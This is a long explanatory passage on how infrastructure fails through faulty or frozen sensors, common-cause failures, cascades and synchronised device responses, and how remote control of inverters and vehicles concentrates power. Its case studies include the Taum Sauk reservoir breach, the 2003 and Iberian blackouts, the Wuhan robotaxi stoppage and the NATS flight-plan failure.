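A sensor that breaks completely often sends an impossible value, which software can reject, but a sensor that drifts by a degree a month is harder to detect because each day's reading is plausible. A frozen reading is also plausible, and its effect depends on the value at which it froze. With the step controller described earlier, a reading stuck at 61°F would keep a heater on all night, while one stuck at 66°F would keep both heaters off.

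When something is hard to measure, engineers measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for it. Automatic control makes a proxy such as air temperature less informative, because the controller holds the greenhouse at 65°F whether the crop is thriving or dying. Falsified readings affect a controller much as sensor drift does, but someone can choose false values that agree with one another. Comparing readings from the same network may then fail to reveal the error, but a thermometer that the grower reads by eye might reveal it.

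### The Taum Sauk reservoir

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri stores energy by pumping water to a mountaintop reservoir, then generates electricity by letting it run back down. The upper reservoir held about 1.5 billion gallons, according to Rogers and Watkins of Missouri University of Science and Technology. It had no spillway to carry excess water away safely, so preventing an overflow depended on stopping the pumps in time.

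*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an investigation for the federal energy regulator, traced the reservoir's collapse largely to changes that its owner, AmerenUE, made in autumn 2004. The company lined the leaking reservoir with a plastic membrane and replaced its level sensors. The new sensors sat in plastic pipes deep in the water and measured its pressure, from which a computer calculated the level. Earlier instruments had been anchored to the concrete, but bolts would have pierced the new liner, so the installers hung the pipes from steel cables secured only at the top and bottom of the reservoir.

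The flow from the pumps probably pushed the pipes sideways. As a pipe bent, it pulled the sensors upward, which left less water above them and made the calculated level too low.

Staff had warnings. On 27 September 2005, when the display showed a normal full reservoir, they climbed onto a vehicle and saw water within four inches of the top of the wall. They removed one of the three sensors from the average because it differed from the others by a foot, and added 0.4 feet to the result. In October they noticed that the pipes had moved, so they set the pumps to stop at a water level two feet lower. The Southeast Missourian reported that the plant's superintendent later told police of feeling pressure over this change because a lower reservoir produced less electricity.

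Two backup probes near the top of the wall were supposed to stop the pumps if water touched them. At first either probe could do this, but staff changed the program so that both had to stay wet for 60 seconds. They also raised the probes. The embankment had settled unevenly since 1963, and parts of the wall were lower than the probes.

| Point | Elevation (feet) |
|---|---|
| Top of the wall as built | 1,599.0 |
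| Upper backup probe, as found after the collapse | About 1,597.7 |
| Lower backup probe, as found after the collapse | About 1,597.4 |
| Lowest part of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Displayed level at which the last pump would stop automatically | 1,594.0 |
| Displayed level when the operator stopped it | 1,593.7 |

Water would therefore spill over the wall before it reached either probe. St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007) reports that police concluded staff had effectively disabled the backup. Hendron and colleagues found no record of when or why anyone raised the probes to their final position, but an internal email suggests that staff wanted to stop waves from causing needless shutdowns.

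Nobody was on site on the night of 13 December. Dispatchers in St. Louis decided when to pump, and operators at another dam ran the pumps remotely. One pump stopped automatically at 4:39 am. At 5:15 the remote operator stopped the other manually, following instructions to stop it just before the automatic cut-off. Hendron and colleagues estimate that water had been flowing over the wall since about 5:07. The water eroded the embankment, which gave way at about the time the pump stopped, and the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. According to Courthouse News, the flood swept away a park caretaker's house and injured the family of five, but killed nobody.

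The operator could stop the pump and, according to the display, did so on time. The water was rising by a foot every 15 minutes, so stopping 15 minutes earlier would probably have kept it behind the wall. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operator had causal power but lacked epistemic access. Missouri's utility regulator blamed Ameren's management for failing to repair instruments it knew were faulty.

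Even a perfect reading of the water level would have been a poor measure of safety, because safety depended on the gap between the water and the lowest part of the wall. At the reservoir's normal full level, that gap was only a foot. Hendron and colleagues considered this far too small for the instruments in use, and concluded that a spillway large enough to carry the flow from both pumps would have prevented the failure.

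### Do more sensors make a system safer?

Suppose a pump shuts off when at least two of three level sensors detect high water, and each sensor has a 1% chance of having failed when needed. The system fails if two or three sensors fail. If the failures are independent, with p = 0.01, the chance of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. A single sensor would fail 100 times in 10,000. Requiring two sensors to agree also means that one false signal can't stop the pump.

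Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a shared pipe coming loose. The chance of this common-cause failure is a tenth of 1%, or 10 in 10,000. Each sensor also has a 0.9% chance of failing separately, which adds about 2.4 in 10,000, for a total of about 12 in 10,000.

| Arrangement | Failures per 10,000, all independent | Failures per 10,000, a tenth shared |
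|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 100 |
| Two of three must detect high water | 3 | 12.4 |
| Three of five must detect high water | 0.1 | 10.1 |

Three sensors are still about eight times safer than one. Going from three to five would cut the risk thirtyfold if all failures were independent, but with shared failures it cuts the risk by less than a fifth. Adding more similar sensors can't bring the risk below 10 in 10,000. The actual fraction of failures that sensors share varies from site to site, and at Taum Sauk the moving pipes affected every level sensor still in use.

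Extra sensors can make a system less safe, depending on how it combines them. Suppose two probes each fail independently 1% of the time. If the pump stops when either probe gets wet, it will fail to stop at high water only when both probes fail, or 1 time in 10,000. If both must be wet, it will fail to stop when either probe fails, or 199 times in 10,000, which is almost twice the risk with a single probe. By requiring both, Taum Sauk's staff reduced needless shutdowns but gave up the protection that the second probe had provided.

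A larger network also contains more faulty sensors. If 1% of 5,000 sensors are wrong at any time, operators have 50 bad readings to deal with, on top of the needless alarms described earlier.

### The solar storm of May 2024

A shared cause can also lie outside the equipment. The geomagnetic storm of 10 to 12 May 2024 was the most intense in more than two decades, according to *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025). Charged particles in the upper atmosphere disturbed the satellite signals that many tractors use to steer. John Deere's *Older GPS Receivers Disrupted by Solar Storm* compares the effect to signals getting lost in fog.

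Planting in straight rows needs greater accuracy than ordinary satellite positioning provides, so many farms use base stations. These are fixed receivers at known locations that calculate the current error in the satellite signals and send tractors a correction. The solar storm disturbed the base stations' own signals, so the corrections added errors. Precision Farming Dealer reported that a dealer in Nebraska and Kansas advised customers to turn the corrections off. According to Agriculture Dive, the storm affected all GPS systems, not only Deere's. In FOX Weather's *Extreme solar storms took tractors in circles while farmers were planting crops*, a forecaster recalls hearing from North Dakota farmers whose tractors, normally accurate to a centimetre, were 10 feet off course.

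A second satellite receiver on the same tractor would have had much the same trouble. Unlike the operators at Taum Sauk, a driver in the cab could see that the tractor was going the wrong way, but the cause was harder to identify. *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* (Griffin, 2024) advises farmers to find out whether the cause is a local hardware fault or a solar storm, since repairing a working receiver wastes time during planting.

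*Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that delayed planting cost maize growers in 12 states between $69.6 million and $1.7 billion. The range is wide because the losses were modelled from assumptions about how many farms were vulnerable, how fast they could plant and how much a delay reduces the harvest. In the most recent figures the paper cites, farmers used automated guidance on 72% of planted acreage in the United States. Many farmers steered by hand and kept planting, but without satellite positioning they lost the system that shuts off individual rows over ground already planted. Some planters are also too wide to use the physical markers that once guided drivers.

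Griffin reports that developers are working on farm robots that navigate with cameras and so depend less on satellites.

### Different kinds of measurement

A camera and a satellite receiver are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Using different kinds of sensor would also help the pump. Suppose a different kind of level sensor, also with a 1% chance of failure, could stop the pump on its own. If its failures were independent of those of the original three, all the protection would fail about once in 80,000 times. That is a hundredfold reduction in risk, compared with less than a fifth from adding two more sensors of the same kind.

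Backup sensors are hard to make independent of the main ones, because the same people may install and adjust both. Unlike the main pressure sensors, Taum Sauk's backup probes detected water by the current it conducts, and they performed well in tests after the collapse. But Hendron and colleagues found that people making key decisions about the new system didn't know the height of the lowest part of the wall to within a foot, which undermined both the normal shutdown level and the backup.

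Engineers can also check whether readings are physically consistent with one another. At Taum Sauk, a pressure gauge in the power station, at the other end of the pipe from the reservoir, could indicate the water level when the pumps and turbines were off. On the morning before the collapse, it twice gave a level 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors did. The gauge was less precise than the sensors, and 4.2 feet is under half a per cent of its 900-foot range, so staff might have dismissed one such comparison. But the two measurements had agreed closely from January to March, so the new difference was hard to explain as ordinary imprecision.

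The pumps' output provided another check on the level readings. On the last night, the displayed level stayed flat for 12 minutes while both pumps were running, which at that height should have raised the water by about two feet. Hendron and colleagues think the sensors were rising with the water. A program comparing the pumps' output with the change in level could have raised an alarm before midnight, more than five hours before the collapse.

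Pervasive sensing can do the most for safety when measurements are wrong or missing. Errors in flow, pressure, power use or level readings can be found if a person or program compares the readings with one another.

Power grids use a more elaborate check called state estimation. A program combines measurements from across the network with a mathematical model of it to find the voltages and flows that fit best. A wrong reading stands out because it conflicts with the others, but the model must also be right. *August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes a failure on 14 August 2003 at MISO, the grid coordinator for the American Midwest. At about 12:15 pm, MISO's program produced a large mismatch because the model included a power line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on, then went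 to lunch. When staff restarted them, the wrong status of another line kept the program from reaching a solution. It was not fully back in operation until 4:04 pm.

### Silent alarms in Ohio

That same afternoon, alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stalled shortly after 2:14 pm, and the operators there did not know. The control system kept collecting mostly valid data, but operators who relied on alarms to direct their attention took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed.

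When the main server failed at 2:41 pm, its programs moved automatically to a backup computer. The alarm program was still stalled there, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Some charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 pm, and its diagnostics indicated that every program was running. No alarms were arriving, but the technicians didn't ask the operators about them.

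People outside the control room had better information. A neighbouring utility, AEP, called at 2:32 pm to report that a line had briefly disconnected. AEP had its own instruments at the other end of that line, so its call amounted to an independent measurement. FirstEnergy's operator had no matching alarm and dismissed the report. After 3:05 pm, three major lines failed when they touched overgrown trees. NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, found in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm system. The disturbance left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

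An alarm system can warn of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such feature. In one simple method, the system sends a test signal every minute to a separate device, which sounds if the signal stops. Displays can also show the age of each reading, so that operators can tell whether a flat line means the process is stable or the computer has failed.

### Loss of view in Poland

Engineers call it "loss of view" when operators cannot see the true condition of a process, whether or not they realise it. FirstEnergy's operators did not realise they had lost view. When attackers struck Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025, the loss of view at wind and solar farms was easier to recognise because communication stopped.

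*Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national computer security team, CERT Polska, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms. The attacks damaged the equipment that links each farm to the regional grid operator. The farms kept generating, but the operator could no longer monitor or control them as intended. CyberScoop reported that the American cybersecurity agency CISA called this a "loss of view and control".

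The sites kept generating, which prevented an immediate loss of supply, but the situation was still unsafe. If demand falls or a line overloads, a grid operator may need some sites to produce less, and after the attack the operator could not send that command remotely. The remaining safeguard was the sites' local protective relays, some of which the attackers had also targeted.

Heating plants were also targets. At a large plant that supplies almost half a million customers, security software blocked the destructive program and heating continued. At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the steam turbine and water treatment system shut down, but operators responded quickly and customers kept their heat and electricity.

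The smaller plant's staff could see that the equipment had stopped, but they misjudged the cause. Maintenance was under way that day, and CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that they first blamed a mistake by the contractor's engineers. A wrong diagnosis can be dangerous even when operators restore the equipment, because whoever stopped it may still be able to stop it again.

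### How well owners monitor their networks

A plant can have thousands of sensors on its pipes and machines and still keep no useful record of the commands sent over its control network. The sensor readings show that a valve closed, but without network records, investigators may be unable to tell whether an operator, a faulty program, an AI system or an intruder closed it.

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that too many industrial organisations are in this position. Some monitor their office computers but not their operational technology, and can't establish what happened after an incident. Lee reports that organisations with comprehensive monitoring of their industrial networks detected and contained ransomware (software that locks data until the victim pays) in an average of five days, compared with an industry average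 of 42.

Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, and the comparison doesn't show that monitoring alone made the difference. Companies that invest in it probably also have more security staff and better-rehearsed plans. Lee also doesn't say what share of industrial networks are unmonitored. The Polish heating plant still illustrates the problem. Its staff reported the stoppage only for information, and CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it knew of similar events elsewhere. The investigation took more than three months.

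## How failures spread through connected systems

Most faults stay where they start. When a pump stops, for example, its spare takes over and a technician repairs the broken one the next day. A fault spreads when other machines have to take on the failed part's work, when they all depend on that part, or when they all react to the same event in the same way. These mechanisms need different remedies, although people tend to call any large failure a cascade.

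### Cascades, shared dependencies and synchronised responses

In a cascade, one failure puts more strain on other parts, which fail in turn. Suppose a large greenhouse has many heaters and one breaks on a freezing night. The others run without a pause until a second overheats and cuts out, which leaves even more work for the rest. If each failure causes m further failures on average, one initial fault leads to an expected total of

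1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

failures, as long as m is below 1. With m = 0.5 the total is 2, and with m = 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or above, the cascade can continue until nothing is left to fail. The value of m depends on how close the parts already are to their limits, so a fault that does no harm in mild weather can shut down everything in a frost.

A shared dependency is a service that many parts need, so they all stop when it stops, as greenhouse heaters do when their only controller fails. Such a shutdown is a common-cause failure, like the one at Taum Sauk, where loose pipes made every level sensor read incorrectly, but it can affect machines across a city or a continent.

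Synchronised responses can cause a failure even when no part is broken. For example, fifty growers in one valley might buy the same controller and keep its factory settings. On the first cold evening, all fifty controllers would switch on electric heaters within a few minutes and overload the local power line, even though each did what its owner wanted.

| Mechanism | What limits it | What does little good |
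|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Spare capacity, and switches that cut off the failing part | Extra parts that also run close to their limits |
| Shared dependency | A different kind of backup, or the ability to run without the service | A second copy of the same service |
| Synchronised response | Varied settings and gradual reactions | More reliable controllers |

### Normal accidents and high reliability

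The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means there is little slack, so steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with few substitutes if something goes wrong. In such systems, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

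Perrow also doubted that better management could solve the problem. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central command and drilled responses. Perrow thought no organisation could do both. Adding safety devices may not help either, since each new device can interact with the others.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, replied with examples of organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They began studying these organisations in the 1980s, including aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found that carrier crews switched between centralised and decentralised control. When the pace rose, decisions moved from senior officers to whoever knew most about the problem, and moved back afterwards. The crews also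 trained constantly and treated small errors as warnings.

Both sides are hard to refute. A long safe record is compatible with Perrow's theory, because normal accidents can be rare. After any accident, a defender of high-reliability organisations can find a lapse. Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, objected that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues argued that reliability isn't the same as safety, because every component can work as its designers intended while the system fails. Something close to that happened in Spain.

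### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts (MW) in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and its first caused by voltage that was too high.

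Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltage tends to rise at those times. Operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, and in Spain they did this manually.

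| Time | What happened | What operators could do |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage swung back and forth across Iberia | Cut exports, connect lines, disconnect reactors |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second, slower swing affected much of Europe | The same again, and look for a power station to start |
| 12:22–12:28 | Voltage climbed | Connect five reactors, call up a gas plant |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Voltage rose fast as wind and solar output fell | Connect more reactors, if they could decide and act within a minute |
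| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW | Nothing that would take effect in time |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz | Nothing |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnected in five provinces | Nothing |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Nothing |
| 12:33:21 | Protective relays opened the alternating-current lines to France | Nothing |
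| 12:33:24 | The last link to France shut down and the grid collapsed | Start restoring power |

Operators had the most time to decide whether to replace a power station in Andalusia, which was due to help control voltage but broke down the evening before the blackout. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, reports that the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, replaced it for the night but concluded the next morning, after security assessments, that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the expert panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, though this doesn't establish that this one plant would have been enough.

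During the swings, the operators followed a protocol agreed with France. According to a Spanish government investigation, they reduced exports to France to 1,500 MW and later to 1,000 MW, and connected seven high-voltage lines in addition to three they had connected earlier that morning. This damped the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The operators had disconnected eight reactors because the voltage dropped too far at the low points of the swings, and they connected five when it climbed again. At 12:26 they called up the gas plant that could start soonest, but it needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid failed seven minutes after the call.

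By 12:32 the swings were over and the voltage was within limits. Operators had about 58% of their reactor capacity connected, by ENTSO-E's figures. Connecting the rest would have helped, but they didn't have time. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the voltage rise.

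Much of that equipment could not help. Large wind and solar plants in Spain operated at a fixed power factor, which means that the reactive power they absorb, Q, stays in proportion to the power they generate, P:

Q = κP

Albustami and Taha calculate κ as about 0.2 for a typical setting. When these plants cut their output by about 500 MW in under a minute, they therefore absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power, just as the grid needed them to absorb more. Spanish rules at the time required them to operate this way. The rules required conventional power stations to respond to voltage, but several large ones did not fully meet this requirement.

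The cascade began when the equipment behind the Granada transformer disconnected. That equipment had been absorbing 165 megavars, so losing it raised the voltage for its neighbours, and each later disconnection did the same. Synchronism was lost 22 seconds after the Granada trip. In the earlier formula, m had risen above 1, partly because Spain left almost no margin. It allowed its main network to reach 435 kilovolts, but some generators were required to stay connected only up to that voltage.

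The operators' screens would not have shown how near the limit some plants were. The main network near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer disconnected, well within the permitted range, but the relay that disconnected it was measuring the voltage on the other side of the transformer. Albustami and Taha propose software that estimates the voltage at every such relay and checks whether the next event could set off a chain of disconnections. In simulations, including a 2,000-node network that reproduces the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the relays' reaction time. It would need plants' relay settings, some of which grid operators do not have, though it can identify plants where missing data prevent a conclusion.

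The last layer of protection also worked as designed. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls, and automatic equipment disconnects some customers to restore the balance. This defence is meant for a shortage of power. During an overvoltage, disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines and can raise the voltage further.

Who was at fault is still disputed. Red Eléctrica (2025) concluded that the first plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and that power stations failed to absorb the required reactive power. The panel also found faulty protection settings and weak support from generators, but it criticised the manual reactors and the wide voltage range as well, and assigned no liability. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that it couldn't explain several early disconnections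 because the plants' owners had no fault recordings.

Perrow's theory fits the last half hour well, because a remedy for one problem quietly worsened another and the collapse was too fast for anyone to work out why. But Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled systems with fairly simple interactions, so either he misjudged them or they have become more complex since 1984. The earlier history fits the high-reliability researchers' view better. According to a statement in the Congreso de los Diputados, Spain's lower house, overvoltage had disconnected several sites on 22 April, and some of the same plants were among the first to disconnect six days later. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, argues that conditions that day were challenging but should have been manageable. The panel now wants grid operators to investigate every unexpected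 disconnection, as a carrier crew would investigate a small error.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, as Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out in heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt.

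The official explanation is only "system failure". In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. A passenger also recalled customer service saying that the network had failed. A lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped at about the same time, but a faulty software update could have had the same effect. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000, so if every car needed the same connection, most must have been either off the road that evening or protected in some way the account doesn't explain.

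If the cars did lose their link, the stoppage differed from the one in San Francisco three months earlier, when cars could reach Waymo's staff but had to wait for an answer. More staff would not have helped cars that couldn't contact them. The rule would also have made cars with a shared dependency stop at the same time. Stopping is reasonable for one car that has lost contact, but when 100 cars stop at once, some in the middle lanes of ring roads, they block the people sent to move them.

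Chinese authorities then suspended new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). In July, San Vicente reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) that authorisations had resumed. Apollo Go restarted in Wuhan in August, at first only in outlying districts with lighter traffic. A mandatory national standard, in final draft since June, would require a car to handle the situation with its own equipment when communication is unstable or remote help fails. That is the right remedy for a lost link, but it would not prevent a stoppage caused by a fault in software that every car carries.

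### One flight plan, two computers

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday in England, the system that processes flight plans for British air traffic control failed. The main computer and its backup stopped within seconds of each other, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. NATS, the company that runs the service, published an account of the cause the following week, and an independent review for the Civil Aviation Authority examined the response.

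An airline had filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross British airspace. The route included two navigation points with the same code, DVL, one in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in northern France. To extract the British part of the route, the program searched for the point where the flight would leave British airspace, but it matched the code to the wrong place and produced a route that made no sense. Because it couldn't verify that its data were safe to give to controllers, it shut down, as its designers intended. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and shut down too.

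A second computer protects against a broken disk or power supply, but not against a logic error that both computers share. The system had handled more than 15 million plans without this combination occurring, so nothing in its record pointed to the error. A design that set aside the one problematic plan for a person to examine and continued processing the rest would have avoided the shutdown.

Staff then had to enter flight plans manually, at about 60 an hour compared with several hundred for the automatic system. If 300 plans arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 240 an hour. NATS therefore restricted the number of flights.

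Controllers already had about four hours of flight data stored, so they could work normally at first. This gave engineers a long time to restore automatic processing, but they needed about six hours. The review found that an engineer had to travel an hour and a half to the site because the necessary restart couldn't be done remotely. More than four hours passed before anyone asked for help from the software's manufacturer, which had the relevant expertise.

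Air traffic control was one of the Berkeley researchers' original examples of high reliability, and the failure partly supports their view. Controllers kept aircraft safely apart all day by accepting fewer of them, but the service failed and passengers had their flights cancelled. A power grid has no equivalent option that works in 22 seconds.

### The 50.2 Hz rule

European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when power stations generate more than customers use and falls when they generate less. In the mid-2000s, German technical rules required small solar installations to disconnect at once if the frequency rose above 50.2 Hz, and several other European countries had similar rules. This makes sense for a single roof, because disconnecting it reduces the excess power on the grid.

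By 2011 Germany had so many solar panels that the rule requiring them to switch off when the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz had become dangerous. If rooftop systems were generating 10,000 MW on a sunny day and a fault elsewhere pushed the frequency to that level, they would all switch off automatically. Continental Europe's fast reserve is about 3,000 MW, enough to cover the loss of its two largest generating units, so the grid would go from a slight surplus to a shortage of up to 7,000 MW that its reserves couldn't fill. If the frequency then recovered, the inverters (the devices that connect the panels to the grid) might all automatically switch back on together and start the problem again.

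The frequency rarely gets that high, but it did on 4 November 2006. After a German operator switched off a line so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it, other lines overloaded and the European grid split into three parts. The north-eastern part had too much power, and its frequency went above 51 Hz.

Germany's revised rule made the response gradual. Above 50.2 Hz, a new inverter reduces its output by 40% for every additional hertz, so the total reduction is

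0.4 × (f − 50.2) × P

where f is the frequency and P the output at 50.2 Hz. At 50.3 Hz, the 10,000 MW of solar power falls by 400 MW instead of disappearing. A 2012 regulation also required the operators of local distribution grids to have more than 300,000 existing systems modified, some of which received staggered cut-off points. The inverters still all respond to the same signal, but their combined response is now in proportion to the problem.

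The Iberian blackout showed that small solar systems can react together to voltage as well as frequency. According to Power Magazine, data from two inverter manufacturers linked the voltage rise in Spain to rooftop systems switching themselves off. Grid operators could not see or control most of these systems.

### Thermostats on the same schedule

A smart thermostat saves energy by letting a home cool overnight and warming it before people get up. Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University used data from real thermostats to model electrically heated homes in New York State. They found that many households kept similar default schedules, so their heating started at about the same time in the morning and raised peak demand on the grid.

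Suppose 100,000 homes each have a 3-kilowatt heater. Overnight, each heater runs 20% of the time to hold the night temperature, and because the heaters switch on and off at different moments, total demand stays near 60 MW. At 6 am every thermostat raises its setpoint by three degrees. All the heaters then run continuously for an hour, and demand jumps to 300 MW, five times the night level. Once the homes are warm, each heater runs 30% of the time and demand settles at 90 MW.

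| Start of heating | Highest demand |
|---|---|
| No warm-up, night temperature held | 60 MW |
| All homes at 6 am | 300 MW |
| Homes spread evenly between 5 and 8 am | 160 MW |

With staggered starts, only a third of the homes are warming up at any time. At 8 am, those homes draw 100 MW and the homes that have already warmed up draw 60 MW. This almost halves the peak, though some households wake to a cold kitchen and others pay to heat an empty one. No household has a reason to accept the inconvenience, because one home's start time makes no noticeable difference to the total. A manufacturer could reduce the peak by giving each thermostat a slightly different default start time. Price signals need more care, because if every thermostat turns the heating on in the same cheap hour, the peak moves to that hour.

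A supervisor who checked each thermostat or solar inverter individually would find nothing wrong, because the fault comes from many devices sharing the same setting. Finding it requires knowing how many devices share that setting, and for equipment in private homes, there may be no one who knows.

### Does connection stop more failures than it spreads?

These cases are a biased sample, because investigators write long reports on the failures that spread and hardly any on the ones that don't. Faults occur on a grid all the time, and protective relays isolate most of them in a fraction of a second without anyone outside the control room noticing.

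Connected regions can help one another. If every European country ran its grid alone, each would need enough reserve to replace its own largest power station, which many would struggle to afford. Together they can share a reserve of about 3,000 MW. In the 2006 disturbance, the grid split into three parts, and the western part was short of power. Automatic equipment contained the disturbance by cutting off more than 15 million households within seconds. The rest kept their power, and operators rejoined the three parts in under 40 minutes.

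Something similar protected France during the 2025 Iberian blackout, when relays opened the lines to Spain before the collapse could cross the border. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that France lost about 7 MW of demand and that one nuclear plant disconnected. Portugal lost all power because its grid remained joined to Spain's, even though no generator in Portugal disconnected until 12:33:18.

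Speed and connection therefore both helped and did harm. The relays that opened the French lines protected a whole region, whereas the relays at Spanish solar plants protected only the plants' own equipment and made conditions worse for everyone else. A fast controller that responds to the wrong quantity spreads a failure sooner. The panel calls for more automation, including automatic reactors, because people can't act quickly enough, but it also wants better settings for the automation already there.

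Connecting systems can replace frequent small failures with rare large ones. Suppose ten separate regions of a million people each have a blackout once every 10 years. On average, a million people a year lose power. If connecting the regions prevents those blackouts but causes a general one every 50 years, the average falls to 200,000. Connection is then better unless a general blackout does more than five times as much harm to each person affected as a regional one. A general blackout might do that much harm, since hospitals can't send patients to the next region and repair crews have no working phones.

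Recovery also depends on connections between systems. After the Iberian collapse, operators tried to restart parts of Spain from local power stations. Several attempts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring in electricity from neighbouring areas. The first power to reach the Spanish grid came from France and Morocco.

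## How automated control can concentrate power

Control is concentrated when a few parties can command or disable a large share of the machines that others depend on. Those parties may be manufacturers, utilities, governments, or someone who has stolen one of their passwords. When Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, the police blamed a system failure, but a company that can control so many machines remotely could also stop them on purpose, or refuse to restart them until their owners accept its terms.

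### Control, ownership, market share and surveillance

A household that owns a solar inverter can have less control over it than the manufacturer does. The consultancy DNV mapped who can control inverters in *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a report for the industry association SolarPower Europe. Manufacturers typically have full access to rooftop inverters, so they can change settings, install new software and switch the inverters off, while owners normally get only basic user functions. At plants above 1,000 kilowatts, manufacturers usually lose direct access once the plant is running, and professional operators take over.

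A company's market share is a poor guide to how much equipment it can control. A company that sold every mechanical thermostat in a country would control none of them after the sale. Solarman, by contrast, runs a cloud platform for managing solar equipment and can reach about 200 gigawatts of it. Security researchers at Bitdefender found flaws that would have let an attacker take over any account on the platform.

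Surveillance gives someone information but no power to act, as when a utility can read a household's electricity meter but can't switch off the supply.

### A measure of concentrated control

A simple ratio shows whether one party's control could endanger a whole system:

R = C / L

C is the capacity one account can command, and L is the sudden loss the system is built to survive. An account here means any set of credentials that can send commands, whoever uses it.

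For continental Europe's grid, L is the 3 GW fast reserve, which ENTSO-E applies to a sudden surplus as well as a sudden shortage. Suppose one company can command a million home inverters of 5 kW each. In full sun they produce 5 GW, so R is 5/3, or about 1.7. If only 70% of them are online, R falls to 1.2, and at night it is zero. Someone who wanted to do damage would choose a sunny hour, so a regulator should look at the highest value of R.

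Real manufacturers can reach far more than this. DNV estimated how much inverter capacity each company shipped to Europe from 2015 to 2023, and assumed the company could reach 70% of it. The last column below gives a more cautious estimate. It includes only rooftop systems, which made up 65% of Europe's solar capacity in 2024, and is based on the assumption that they are running at half power.

| Manufacturer | Shipped to Europe (GW) | R if 70% is reachable | R on cautious assumptions |
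|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (China) | 114 | 27 | 8.6 |
| Sungrow (China) | 54 | 13 | 4.1 |
| SMA (Germany) | 30 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
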